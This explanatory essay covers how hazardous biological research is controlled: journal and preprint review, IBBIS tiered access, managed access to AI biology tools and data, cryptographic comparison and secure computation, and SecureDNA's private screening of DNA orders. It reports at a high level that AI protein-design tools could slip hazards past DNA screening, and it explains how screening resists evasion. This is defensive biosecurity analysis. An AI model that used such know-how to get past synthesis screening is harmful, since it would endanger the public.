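Most hazardous papers never reach a national board. If anyone reviews them for security, it is usually a journal. The Daily Cardinal's *national security to be considered in scientific journal* (2003) reported on the agreement that followed the mousepox and poliovirus papers. In it, 32 scientists and editors encouraged journals to change or omit papers whose potential harm might outweigh their benefits. They gave no examples of what would be too dangerous to print, so each editor had to decide.

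The American Society for Microbiology, which publishes many of the field's journals, set up a Responsible Publications Committee after the H5N1 dispute. Its staff flag worrying papers, and a diverse group of experts then discusses them in depth. At the National Academies workshop, Imperiale said the society had asked authors to change their manuscripts but had never rejected one because of biosafety or biosecurity concerns. He did not say how many papers the experts had discussed or how many had changed.

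Without those numbers, the lack of rejections is hard to interpret. Dangerous papers may be rare, authors may nearly always be able to make a paper acceptable by removing something, or the experts may be reluctant to reject a colleague's finished work. Imperiale himself said that publication is far too late to stop anything, that most people who do this kind of review do not really know what the concerns are, and that some authors try other journals until one accepts.

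Some hazardous papers also come from people who have never had to think about security. Imperiale and Relman mention a 2005 study that mathematically modelled how vulnerable the American milk supply was to deliberate contamination. The study involved no laboratory work, so the usual safety committees would have had nothing to inspect. Imperiale, a professional virologist, admitted at the workshop that he had not heard of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, until he joined the biosecurity board. A modeller or software developer could easily be unaware of it too.

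Authors can also avoid journals by posting their papers online first. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press told the workshop that the preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv screen submissions for dangerous material and review those that seem riskier more closely. He said the servers need more resources and a better way to know what to worry about. At Dryad, a research data repository, staff check every submission for sensitive material. If they decide not to publish a dataset, they refer the authors to a repository with stricter access. Having a suitable custodian to suggest helps because a reviewer who can only reject a doubtful paper may let it through instead.

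### Tiers of access at IBBIS

A study in Science on 2 October 2025 used such a custodian from the start. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for anything dangerous. Researchers at Microsoft and their partners found that AI design tools could rewrite the proteins of known hazards in ways the software missed. This information was useful to the people who maintained the software, but it could also help someone evade it.

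Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the team handled the flaw. The project began in late 2023 and stayed confidential for two years. The researchers followed the practice of computer security experts, who tell a program's makers about a weakness and keep it secret until a fix is ready. They worked privately for ten months with DNA companies and others on ways to test and improve the screening software, and published only after the improvements were in wide use.

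They still had to decide what to put in the paper, and the government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts they consulted disagreed. Some wanted everything published so that the work could be reproduced, while others urged restraint. The team left the most sensitive data and computer code out of the paper. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, looks after the withheld material.

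IBBIS divides the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. A researcher who wants access gives their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request and is supposed to approve only legitimate scientists doing relevant work. Approved applicants sign an agreement suited to the material, including a promise not to disclose it, before they receive anything.

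Under the arrangement, IBBIS can declassify material when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft's team gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews permanently. Neither the uranium committee nor the botulinum team had made similar long-term plans. Microsoft says this was, to its knowledge, the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to an information hazard.

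Microsoft's account sets out the rules but gives no figures for applications, approvals or refusals, so we can't tell from it how strict or quick the committee is. FITBIR, an older US database on brain injuries, gives an idea of what is feasible. According to its *Access Data*, a committee takes about ten business days to approve a request, and approval lasts for one year. That committee protects patients' privacy, which is probably easier to assess than an applicant's intentions. A committee that must judge whether a well-qualified biologist might later poison people may need longer and will sometimes be wrong.

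It also matters that the authors do not decide who gets the data. Under its *Data Access Guidelines*, IDDO, an organisation that stores data on infectious diseases, lets contributors either decide for themselves who may use their data or delegate the decision to an independent committee. IDDO encourages them to delegate, mainly because it saves work and speeds up requests. With hazardous findings, delegation also stops authors from turning away a rival or a critic. Somebody who suspects that the Microsoft study exaggerated the flaw can apply to IBBIS for the data, whereas critics of the botulinum finding had to wait for the team that made it.

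The arrangement's main weakness is that a researcher who has downloaded a file can copy it, lose it or pass it on, and the custodian may never find out. As Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said at the National Academies workshop, "Once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control." A non-disclosure agreement may deter a careful scientist who values their reputation, but it would do little to deter someone planning an attack.

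### Proposals for biological data and tools

Two proposals from early 2026 would extend tiered access from a single study to a large part of biology. Carter's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, covers AI programs that predict or design molecules. Bloomfield and colleagues, writing in *Science*, cover the data used to train such programs.

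Carter drew on interviews with more than 20 experts. Her framework balances security against fair access, so that a qualified researcher at a little-known institution has a reasonable chance of approval. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary on both proposals by an academic at the University of Virginia, explains that Carter's framework sorts tools into four levels of risk. Anyone could use the safest tools without a check. Users of the riskiest would have to document their project and have their institution oversee it.

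Many of these tools could run on the developer's computers, so that users send questions and get answers without having a copy of the program. The developer could then watch for misuse and withdraw access, which partly answers Brase's objection. However, the developer would also see what each user was working on, and a laboratory like D might not want to submit a question that hinted at its finding.

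Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on the safety levels for laboratories. The lowest would carry no special restrictions, and each higher level would add controls to those below it. The strictest would apply mainly to new data that connect a virus's genes with properties such as how easily it spreads. Most biological data would stay open. As evidence that controls on data could work, Bloomfield and colleagues cite two AI models that did substantially worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left certain viral data out of training.

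These proposals require far more work than a single custodian like IBBIS does, because somebody has to classify each new dataset and tool. At the National Academies workshop, Jennifer Gibson of Dryad thought the technology would be fairly easy to build but found it harder to say who should be responsible, and she warned against leaving the responsibility to individual researchers. Brase added that some products do not divide into tiers. A dataset can have a summary and a full version, but a user either has access to a design system or does not.

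The Virginia commentator likes both proposals but doubts that academics will adopt Carter's. Universities promote scientists partly for releasing software and data openly, which promotion committees took years to value. Most committees would not yet give the same credit for a tool with restricted access, and its developers would also have to pay to keep it running. Carter recommends that funders offer cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly, which would help with the cost but not with promotion. The uranium committee faced a similar difficulty, but it could at least promise authors their original publication dates.

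An epidemic would be the hardest test of these controls. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by the same commentator, considers what would have happened if the data levels had been in force at the start of 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus entered human cells, and companies were using the results to design vaccines. Much of that research might have fallen into the two strictest levels.

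Bloomfield and colleagues anticipate this and recommend that expert panels be able to lift restrictions during an outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew that the outbreak would become a pandemic, and the panel might not yet have met. The commentator concludes that the exception must work quickly and without lengthy deliberation. For example, restrictions on a new virus could lapse automatically when it starts to spread between people, unless the panel acts to keep them. Restrictions would then end if the panel was slow to act. That seems right for a virus already infecting people, but it would be wrong for D's finding, because the secret would be published if the panel failed to meet in time.

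## Comparing secrets and adding estimates by cryptography

Reviewers and custodians have to read two findings to compare them, but cryptography allows some comparisons without an extra reader. In *Comparing Information Without Leaking It*, Fagin, Naor and Winkler (1996) look for simple ways for two people to check whether they have the same information without learning anything else if they don't.

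The Weizmann Institute's *The Envelope Please* describes two managers, Ron and Moshe, who have each received a complaint from an employee who asked to stay anonymous. They want to know whether the same person complained to both of them. If Ron asks "Was it Bob?" and Moshe's complaint came from someone else, Ron has revealed that Bob complained to him. Two laboratories that suspect they have made the same finding face the same problem.

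Fagin and colleagues judge a solution by six criteria. The managers should learn whether their names match and, if both follow the rules, nothing more. No third party should learn anything. Neither manager should be able to profit by cheating, for example by learning the result and keeping it from the other. The method should be cheap and easy to understand, and it should work at a distance. Meeting all six criteria at once may be impossible. Fagin and colleagues thought that existing cryptography did well on everything except simplicity, which matters because people have to trust the method with their secret.

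### Cups, passwords and envelopes

The Weizmann Institute's puzzle page *Comparing Information Without Leaking It* gives a solution by Miki Ajtai of IBM that needs no computer. Suppose there are 20 possible complainers. The managers, Ron and Moshe, line up 20 identical cups and put a name in front of each. Ron drops a folded "Yes" into the cup for his complainer and a "No" into each of the other 19, and Moshe does the same. They remove the names, shuffle the cups and look inside. If one cup contains two "Yes" slips, the same person complained to both managers. If not, they can no longer tell which cup was whose.

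This would be a poor method for laboratories. Labels with employees' names reveal only who works at the company, but the laboratories' labels would have to describe 20 dangerous ideas, and both laboratories would read all of them.

Another trick, which needs no list, is to use a computer's password-change form. Ron types his secret into the box for the new password, and Moshe types his into the box that confirms it. The computer accepts the change only if the two entries are identical. But they have to trust the computer not to record what they type, and one misplaced comma would make the same secret look different.

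The envelope method of Fagin and colleagues avoids both the list and the computer. Each manager turns his name into a row of 0s and 1s by an agreed code. For every place in the row he writes two random numbers, one for 0 and one for 1, and seals them in separate envelopes. Here is an example with a code of only three digits:

| Place | Ron's "0" | Ron's "1" | Moshe's "0" | Moshe's "1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
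| 1 | 17 | 42 | 31 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 29 | 24 | 50 |
| 3 | 55 | 13 | 11 | 38 |

The managers swap envelopes. In private, each opens only the envelopes that spell his own name, then adds those numbers to the ones he wrote for the same digits. If both names are 011, each manager gets 17 + 29 + 13 + 31 + 50 + 38 = 178. If Moshe's name is 010 instead, his total is 193, which doesn't match the other manager's 178, so they can tell that the names differ.

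Ron can't work back from 193 to Moshe's name, because the total includes the 11 from an envelope he never opened. In practice the random numbers would be much larger, which hides the names better and makes it less likely that different names give the same total by chance. An Economist article, reposted by griffin (1998) in *Something really new??*, adds a check against cheating. Each manager hands back his unopened envelopes to prove that he took only one from each pair.

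Computers can replace the envelopes with a technique called oblivious transfer. Pinkas explains a simple version in *Cryptographic techniques for privacy-preserving data mining*. Ron sends Moshe two digital locks but has the key to only one. Moshe locks his "0" number with the first and his "1" number with the second, then sends both back. Ron can open only the number he wants, and Moshe can't tell which one he opened. To stop Ron from secretly keeping both keys, Moshe can demand a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

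### Why exchanging hashes fails

A hash function turns a text into a short, fixed fingerprint called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody can calculate the text from the hash. It may therefore seem safe for two laboratories to compare their findings by comparing hashes.

Pinkas illustrates the problem with exchanging hashes using two teachers who each suspect a student of cheating. If one sends the other the hash of a name, the recipient can hash every name in the class until one matches. A short description of a biological finding may be nearly as easy to guess. If it pairs one of 20,000 genes with one of 1,000 viruses, there are 20 million possibilities, which an ordinary computer could hash in less than a minute. Adding an agreed random number to the text before hashing would stop outsiders, but not the other laboratory, which knows the number.

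To prevent this, each laboratory can scramble its finding with a number that only it knows. The following test uses arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23.

Suppose a public rule turns a description into a number, and laboratories A and D both get 4. A chooses 3 as its private exponent and D chooses 5. Each raises 4 to its own exponent, divides the result by 23 and sends the remainder to the other. A sends 18, the remainder from 4³ = 64, and D sends 12, the remainder from 4⁵ = 1,024. Each then raises the number it received to its own exponent and again takes the remainder after dividing by 23. Both get 3, because both have calculated the remainder from 4¹⁵.

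If D's finding had mapped to 9, D would have sent 8. A would then have reached 6 while D still reached 3, so they would know their descriptions differed.

D can't check guesses against A's 18 as it could against a hash, because it doesn't know the exponent. The 18 could equally be 4³ or 9¹⁰. With a number as small as 23, D could still recover A's 4 by trying every exponent once it had heard A's result. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or other mathematics that is equally hard to search.

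At the end, the two laboratories have to tell each other their results. If A goes first, D learns the answer and can then lie or end the exchange. Fagin and colleagues wanted to rule out this kind of cheating, and preventing it takes extra steps.

Groups can run equality tests too. *Card-Based Overwriting Protocol for Equality Function and Applications* (2024) describes friends who will discuss an election only if they all support the same candidate. They can use a deck of cards to find out whether they all agree, without revealing anyone's preference if they don't. For laboratories, a single answer for the whole group may not be enough. If four laboratories had the same finding and a fifth had a different one, the answer would be no, and the four would not learn that their findings matched.

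### Comparing whole lists

A laboratory with several worrying findings could check them all at once against another list using private set intersection, which reveals the entries two lists share and hides the rest. Apple uses the technique to check people's saved passwords against lists of leaked ones.

The method of Freedman, Nissim and Pinkas, in *Efficient Private Matching and Set Intersection*, relies on a type of encryption that lets people add encrypted numbers, or multiply them by a number they know, without decrypting them. Suppose A's findings map to 3 and 7, and D's to 5 and 7. A writes a formula that equals zero only for its own numbers:

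(3 − y)(7 − y) = 21 − 10y + y²

A encrypts 21, −10 and 1 and sends them to D. D can put its own numbers into the formula but can't read the results. The hidden result is 0 for 7 and −4 for 5. D multiplies each result by a new random number, adds the entry it was testing, and returns both sums in random order. When A decrypts them, it finds a 7 and a meaningless number, so it knows that they share 7 and that D has one other entry. D learns nothing about A's entries unless A tells it about the match or they swap roles and run the test again.

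D can attach a message that A can read only if the entry matches, such as the phone number of someone willing to talk. Freedman and colleagues also describe versions that reveal only how many entries match, or only whether the number exceeds a threshold. Comparing lists of a few findings would take a negligible amount of computation.

### Two wordings of one idea

Like an escrow for ideas, all these tests can fail when two people word the same idea differently. If A writes "virus" and D writes "viruses", the usual rules turn the descriptions into unrelated numbers, and the test finds no match.

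The laboratories could fill in a standard form instead. Suppose it has five questions, such as the type of virus and the kind of change, each with 20 possible answers. Two descriptions of the same finding would be much more likely to match, but there would be only 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible forms. A form that makes honest laboratories more likely to write the same thing also makes it easier for a spy to guess what they wrote.

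Even with a form, A and D might answer one question differently. Fuzzy matching allows for this by accepting entries that are similar but not identical. But *Fuzzy Private Matching*, by Chmielewski and Hoepman, studies a version in which a near match gives one side the other's whole entry, including the parts that differ. If three matching answers out of five are enough, a laboratory that knows the virus, the gene and the effect could learn the technique it was missing, which might be the hardest and most dangerous step.

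Fuzzy matching also helps guessers. A random guess has a one in 3.2 million chance of matching all five answers, but about a one in 860 chance of matching at least three.

The mathematics is easy to get wrong. Chmielewski and Hoepman found that a fuzzy matching method suggested by Freedman and colleagues could reveal entries that did not match. The method was supposed to require two matching answers out of three. In their example, one side had the entries [1, 2, 3] and [1, 4, 5], and the other had [5, 4, 3]. Although [5, 4, 3] matches each of the other entries in only one position, the method could reveal it by combining the two partial matches. Chmielewski and Hoepman offer corrected methods. The simpler one makes a separate comparison for every combination of answers that could match, which is ten for three answers out of five but 184,756 for ten out of 20.

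*Efficient Fuzzy PSI under One-Sided Assumptions* (2026) includes a method for comparing two inputs without showing either side the result. Each side gets a random-looking number, and the two numbers add up to 1 if the inputs match and 0 if they don't. A and D could use this method for each question on the form, each add up their own numbers, and then make one more private comparison to learn whether at least three answers matched. They would get a yes or no instead of each other's entries, which would suit hazardous findings much better.

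As with an escrow, a comparison that answers only "yes" would still confirm a spy's guess. *Double Blind Comparisons* (2011) avoids this by comparing secrets that neither person knows, but a laboratory almost certainly knows its own finding.

A limit on guesses works less well the more the spy already knows. If a service let each laboratory test three entries a month, a spy would need almost 90,000 years to try every form. But a spy who had narrowed the possibilities to 50 could try them all in 17 months. The service could also ask for proof that a laboratory had done the experiment. Pinkas mentions such proofs, but says they have to be designed for each use and are not very efficient.

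### A key made from the idea

One proposal would let people who hold the same idea find each other without a live comparison. A public website would specify a standard way to turn a sentence into an encryption key. Einstein could have typed "Energy is mass times the speed of light squared", generated a key and posted an encrypted message with his contact details. Anyone who later typed the same sentence would get the same key and could read the message.

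Wording is a problem, since "E = mc²" would give a different key. Einstein could post a copy under each of ten likely phrasings, which would raise the chance of a match but also give guessers ten targets.

Guessing is an even bigger problem for a message on a website than for a live test. In a live test, the other laboratory can refuse to continue after three wrong entries, but a spy can download the message and try millions of sentences. The website could specify a method that takes a second to produce each key, which would hardly bother an honest user. Trying 20 million sentences would then take one computer about 231 days, but a thousand computers less than six hours. The message also stays available, so an idea too strange for anyone to guess today might be easy to guess in ten years.

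The website could make guessing harder by helping to create every key. Suppose it has a secret exponent of 5, and D's idea again maps to 4. D raises 4 to a random exponent, say 3, and sends the resulting 18. The website raises 18 to the power 5 and returns 3. D can undo its own exponent, which leaves 12, the remainder of 4⁵. Anyone else with the same idea would also get 12, whatever random exponent they used, and could turn it into the same key.

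The idea stays hidden from the website, which can still count requests and block people who make too many. But the website's operator knows the exponent and could try unlimited guesses. Several organisations could each hold part of the exponent to prevent this, but the system would no longer be a simple public website that works by itself.

### Adding estimates in random shares

Numbers are easier to work with than ideas because everyone writes −1.4 the same way. The five laboratories can therefore add up their estimates without showing them to anyone, even an intermediary. This is a simple example of secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method that lets several parties calculate a joint result from inputs they keep secret.

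Each laboratory splits its estimate into five random numbers, called shares, that add up to it. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other four laboratories. In the table, each row shows how one laboratory splits its estimate, and each column shows the shares one laboratory holds after the exchange.

| Estimate | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Share for D | Share for E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
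| A: −1.6 | 4.1 | −7.3 | 2.8 | 6.0 | −7.2 |
| B: −0.4 | −3.5 | 8.2 | −2.6 | 0.7 | −3.2 |
| C: −1.9 | 5.6 | 1.3 | −9.4 | 3.7 | −3.1 |
| D: +0.3 | −8.8 | 2.4 | 5.1 | −4.2 | 5.8 |
| E: −1.4 | 0.9 | −6.1 | 7.5 | −5.3 | 1.6 |
| **Subtotal** | **−1.7** | **−1.5** | **3.4** | **0.9** | **−6.1** |

Each laboratory announces only its subtotal. The subtotals add up to −5.0, as the original estimates do, so the laboratories learn that the average is −1.0 while the finding stays secret. A knows that D sent it −8.8 but learns nothing about D's estimate from this, because D chose the number at random. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that even a very high or low share reveals nothing about the estimate.

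The laboratories might prefer the median, which is harder for one of them to manipulate. To find it, they have to compare estimates as well as add them. *Secrecy without one-way functions* (2013) gives a simple way to compare two numbers with the help of an intermediary. Suppose B writes its −0.4 as 5.2 − 5.6, and D writes its +0.3 as 9.1 − 8.8. B sends 5.6 to D, and D sends 8.8 to B. B then gives the intermediary 5.2 + 8.8 = 14.0, and D gives it 9.1 + 5.6 = 14.7. The intermediary can announce that D's estimate is higher without knowing either estimate.

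The intermediary does learn that the gap is 0.7. If it told D the gap, D could work out B's estimate. More elaborate methods hide the gap too, and need no intermediary.

### Laboratories that collude or lie

With shares, D's estimate stays hidden unless all four other laboratories work together. If they do, they can subtract their own estimates, which total −5.3, from the published total of −5.0 and find D's +0.3. No method that publishes the total can prevent this. If only A, B and C work together, they learn that D's and E's estimates add up to −1.1, but not what either estimate is.

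The calculation fails if one laboratory drops out before announcing its subtotal, but a different way of making shares avoids this. A could draw a straight line that starts at −1.6 and rises by a random amount at each step, for example 2. A would then give each of the five laboratories one of the next five heights: 0.4, 2.4, 4.4, 6.4 and 8.4. Any two laboratories could use their heights to work out the line and its starting point, −1.6, while one alone would learn nothing about that number. Each laboratory can also add the heights it receives from different lines, which gives it a share of the total.

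With lines like this, the group needs only two laboratories, but any two could secretly recover everyone's estimates. Using curves instead can raise that number to three or four. Pinkas notes that general methods for several parties are secure only if fewer than a half or a third of the parties are dishonest, depending on the method. Five laboratories might meet this condition, but perhaps not if they share an owner or a government.

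A dishonest laboratory can also falsify the sum. If D waits until the others have announced their subtotals, it knows that they add up to −5.9. It can then announce 6.9 instead of 0.9, making the total +1.0 and releasing the finding. To prevent this, each laboratory could first send the others a hash of its subtotal mixed with a long random number, and reveal the subtotal and the random number only after everyone's hash has arrived. Hashing is safe here because nobody can guess the random number. Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that D added its shares correctly.

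Stopping D from lying about its estimate at the start is much harder. The usual test of security, as Pinkas explains, compares a method with an ideal intermediary that collects everyone's inputs, returns the agreed result and never cheats. A method passes if nobody can learn more from it than they would from this intermediary. But D could lie to the intermediary too, so a method can pass even when its result is nonsense. Freedman and colleagues accept that no method can stop people from refusing to take part, entering a false value or leaving early.

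Exaggeration would also be harder to spot, because an estimate of +10 split into shares looks like any other set of random numbers. A zero-knowledge proof could show that every estimate lies within an agreed range, but this would only limit how much someone could exaggerate.

### Combining evidence without showing it

The laboratories could also enter their evidence into the calculation instead of their estimates. If the danger depends on whether two parts of a method are compatible, as in the two-bit example, a program could check both parts and output only "dangerous" or "safe".

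Pinkas describes how two parties can do this for any calculation that a computer can do efficiently, using a method from the computer scientist Andrew Yao. A writes the calculation as a network of simple logical steps and replaces every 0 and 1 with a random code. For each step, A encrypts a small table of results. D gets the codes for its own data by oblivious transfer, so A never learns that data. At each step, D can use its codes to decrypt only one line of the table, which contains the code for the next step, so D sees only meaningless codes until the final answer.

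Someone still has to tell the program in advance which combinations are dangerous. A list of them would itself be hazardous, and it would miss any new danger that a human reviewer might notice.

### Pooling companies' losses

Companies have already used secure computation for data they did not want competitors to see. *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*, from Help Net Security, reports that firms often refused to give details of cyberattacks to a trusted third party because someone might steal the data or release it by accident. Researchers at MIT built a system called SCRAM, which adds up encrypted reports. Each company then uses its own key to help unlock the result, and nobody can read anything unless every company takes part.

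*Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*, an MIT News article, describes a trial with seven large companies, averaging 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue. The companies submitted data on 50 security incidents, and the researchers checked which of almost 200 standard precautions could have prevented them. Three kinds of failure had each cost more than $1 million in total: those involving malware, connections through unauthorised ports (the numbered channels computers use to communicate), and logs of activity on a company's systems.

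Every company said it had blocked unauthorised ports, yet attacks through them caused many of the expensive losses. Daniel Weitzner, one of the researchers, took this as a sign that even well-understood defences can fail. Some companies may also have blocked fewer ports than they believed. An auditor who could read the files might have been able to tell, but a calculation on encrypted answers cannot show whether they are accurate.

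Seven companies were enough to show that the system worked, but too few to estimate the cost of each type of failure. The team hoped to do that with 70 or 80 companies. *Mind the Gap*, a later paper by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, uses similar techniques to estimate a company's cyber risk by comparing its security with that of its peers.

Employers in Boston have used secure computation to measure the pay gap between women and men across their combined workforces without disclosing their payrolls. A company can look up wages in its own records, as it can the losses in the MIT trial. Secure computation could add up Laboratory D's +0.3 just as easily, but that figure is a judgement about the future and cannot be checked against any record.

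## Screening against a hidden list of hazards

Everyone who writes out a given DNA sequence uses the same four letters in the same order, so computers can compare sequences exactly. Ideas would need standard forms or fuzzy matching, because two laboratories may describe the same idea in different words. SecureDNA, a free system that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022, uses exact comparison to check orders for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous sequences. It is designed so that the companies using it can't see the list and the people running it can't see the orders.

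### Why the list needs to be secret

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. Someone could also order parts of a dangerous virus this way, so companies should check what they are making. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2026) dates the first recommendation to screen all orders to 2006. It also reports that the price of made-to-order DNA has fallen more than a thousandfold since scientists first built an infectious virus from it in 2002.

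Most screening software compares DNA orders with the genomes of known pathogens. Harmless genes often resemble dangerous ones, so a human expert has to review the doubtful cases. The expert may then see a customer's trade secret, such as an unreleased drug.

The list of pathogens is also public. This does little harm for smallpox, which everyone knows is dangerous. But suppose scientists realise that an obscure animal virus could cause a pandemic. If the list's maintainers add it, they tell attackers which virus to look for, and if they leave it off, anyone who hears about it can try to order it. MIT Media Lab's *Secure DNA*, the project's description, warns that blocking a new threat openly would give rogue actors a blueprint and a reason to use it.

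### Building the list

SecureDNA's curators cut each dangerous sequence into short, overlapping windows. With windows of four letters, GATTACA becomes GATT, ATTA, TTAC and TACA. The real windows are 30 or 42 letters long, and the list also has windows of 20 amino acids, the units that make up proteins. The software cuts every order the same way and checks whether any of its windows are on the list.

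Dangerous viruses share some stretches of DNA with harmless organisms, so a list of all their windows would cause false alarms. The curators therefore build it from three sets:

(β ∪ β′) ∖ α

Here β contains the windows of controlled sequences, β′ contains altered versions that would probably still work, and α contains windows found in harmless sequences. The curators combine β and β′ and remove anything that is also in α. If GATTACA were dangerous and a harmless bacterium contained ATTA, they would drop ATTA and keep the other three windows, so an order for GATTACA would still match.

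Chance matches are very rare. There are about 2 × 10²⁵ possible 42-letter windows, so even a list of 10 billion would include about one in two quadrillion of them.

The altered versions are meant to stop an attacker from getting past the list by changing a few letters. The curators include as many as 10 million variants for some windows. They choose the windows partly at random, so an attacker can't tell which parts of a sequence the list protects. The attacker would have to make changes throughout the sequence, which would probably stop the virus from working.

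The developers tested this idea on M13, a virus that infects only bacteria. According to SecureDNA's *Manuscripts*, they chose nine windows and made about 21,000 attempts to get round each one, building altered viruses and measuring how well they worked. Some windows reliably blocked the attempts, and their shared features helped the team choose similar windows in regulated pathogens. The evidence for those pathogens is indirect because nobody could responsibly run the same experiment on them.

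### From an order to a verdict

Ordinary hashes would not keep the windows secret. There are about 10¹⁸ possible windows of 30 letters, and a large computing centre calculating a trillion hashes a second could try them all in two weeks. Trying only windows from the genomes of known viruses would take far less time.

SecureDNA instead uses a distributed oblivious pseudorandom function. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to turn each input into an output that looks random to anyone without the key, although the same input always gives the same output. In an oblivious version, the person with the input gets the output without learning the key, and whoever holds the key learns neither the input nor the output. In a distributed version, several parties each hold a share of the key and none of them has all of it. Baum, Berlips and colleagues, in *Efficient Maliciously Secure Oblivious Exponentiations*,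 credit the type that SecureDNA uses to Naor, Pinkas and Reingold, and give the formula

f_K(q) = H(q)^K

The window is q, H is a public rule that turns it into a number, and K is the secret key.

This works like the website with a secret exponent that could help holders of the same idea make the same key. Suppose again that the secret exponent is 5 and that all the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. Three independent key servers share the 5 by means of a straight line that starts at 5 and rises by 1 at each step, so they hold 6, 7 and 8. Any two of them are enough. If a company receives an order with a window that the public rule turns into 4, the check goes as follows:

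| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The company blinds the window with a random exponent, 3 | 4³ | 18 |
| The first key server applies its share, 6 | 18⁶ | 8 |
| The second key server applies its share, 7 | 18⁷ | 6 |
| The company combines the two replies | 8² ÷ 6 | 3 |
| The company removes its own exponent | undo the power of 3 | 12 |

In the fourth step, 8² is 64, which leaves a remainder of 18, and 18 ÷ 6 is 3. Squaring the first reply and dividing by the second gives the company the same result as 18⁵, because 2 × 6 − 7 = 5. The final 12 is the remainder of 4⁵, although no server had the 5 and the company never learned it. The servers' operators saw only the 18, which could have come from any window.

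The company sends the number 12 to a database of hazards that the curators have transformed with the same key. If a listed window also turns into 4, the database contains 12 and reports a match. The company repeats this for every 30-letter window, and a 1,000-letter gene has 971 of them. If any window matches and the customer has no permission, the company should refuse the order.

In principle, the company only needs to learn whether an order matches a hazard on the list. For hazards that are already public, it also learns which part of the order matched, so it can explain the refusal to the customer.

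### Protecting the key

Anyone who obtained the whole key could test guesses without limit and work out both the list and the orders. In Baum and colleagues' example, five servers share the key and any three can do the calculation, so the system still works with two offline. The servers also replace their shares regularly, perhaps every two weeks, so shares stolen before a replacement can't be combined with shares stolen after it.

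Suppose a thief has an independent 1% chance of breaking into each server in any two-week period. If one server held the whole key, the thief would have a 23% chance of stealing it within a year. If five servers each held a share, the thief's chance of getting three shares from the same period would be about 0.03% a year. This advantage would shrink or disappear if one company or government controlled three of the servers.

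The key servers also limit how quickly anyone can send requests, to stop people from guessing the list. This limit works better for DNA than for ideas, because an honest company never needs to check sequences faster than its machines can make them.

A dishonest server could still hide a match by giving a false reply. To catch this, the company includes one extra number in each batch. When the key is new, the servers publish a pair of numbers, here 2 and 9, because 2⁵ leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. The company raises both to the same random power, say 3, and gets remainders of 8 and 16, so it knows that the key turns 8 into 16. Its window is 4, so it chooses 2 as the extra number to make the product 8. The correct replies are 9 for the 2 and 12 for the 4, and their product, 108, leaves 16 as expected. With real, much larger numbers, a false reply to any window would almost certainly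 make the product wrong. Baum and colleagues report that the check adds less than 5% to the computation, and SecureDNA now uses it.

*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025), an independent study, found weak authentication around the cryptography but did not break the cryptography. A later version of the software included a fix.

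If the key stays secret and everyone follows the rules, each party can learn the following:

| Party | What it can learn |
|---|---|
| DNA company | Which parts of its own orders match the list |
| Operator of one key server | How many windows a company is checking |
| Operator of the database | How many windows an order has, whether they recur in other orders, and which listed entries they match |
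| Curator | The hazards that this curator adds |

The company always knows what it is making, so the system protects the customer's secret only from the screening service. Some laboratories make DNA on their own benchtop machines, so the order need not leave the building.

The database's operator can see repeated windows, which leaks a little information but is also useful. Baum and colleagues cite a test in which 36 of 38 companies shipped fragments that together would have been enough to make the 1918 influenza virus. No company could see what the others were sending. A shared database could detect an order split this way without reading its harmless parts, but only if most companies used it.

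### Who decides what goes on the list

Much of the list consists of sequences that national laws and international export controls already restrict. It also includes viruses that the scientific literature describes as possible causes of a pandemic. Each entry has a label showing where it is regulated, and companies can adjust the list to their needs. SecureDNA's staff watch for reports of new threats, add all the windows of a new virus at once, and later replace them with a more carefully chosen set.

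Secret hazards would need a different procedure. MIT Media Lab suggests that a minimum number of authorised experts would have to agree before adding one, and that they could carry the update on paper to each group of servers. So that fewer people know about a threat, it says a handful of experts, or even just one, could have the power to add it without telling anyone else what it is.

If any one expert can add entries, the most worried expert decides what goes on the list, which is the veto problem again. But a mistake does less harm here than in a decision about publication, because a wrong entry blocks some orders only until somebody removes it, and a published sequence can't be taken back. Requiring less agreement to add an entry therefore seems reasonable. However, a wrong entry may stay for years if nobody else is allowed to know about it.

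If Laboratory D's finding were a dangerous DNA sequence, D could enter it secretly in the database instead of publishing it or keeping quiet. D could thus have companies everywhere refuse to make the sequence, and would not have to tell them why. The entry would not stop another laboratory from publishing the same sequence, and Baum and colleagues accept that governments can make any DNA they want without using a company. If Laboratory A also entered the sequence, the two transformed entries would be identical, so the database could in principle reveal that two laboratories held the same secret. Comparing sequences this way would avoid the wording problem that makes an escrow for ideas so hard to build.

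D can't yet screen for undisclosed hazards. When the developers described their prototype in 2024, every hazard on its list was already public, and Baum and colleagues still describe screening for undisclosed threats as a future use. The cryptography has therefore protected customers' orders and the choice of windows and variants, but whether it can protect an unknown hazard hasn't been tested in practice.

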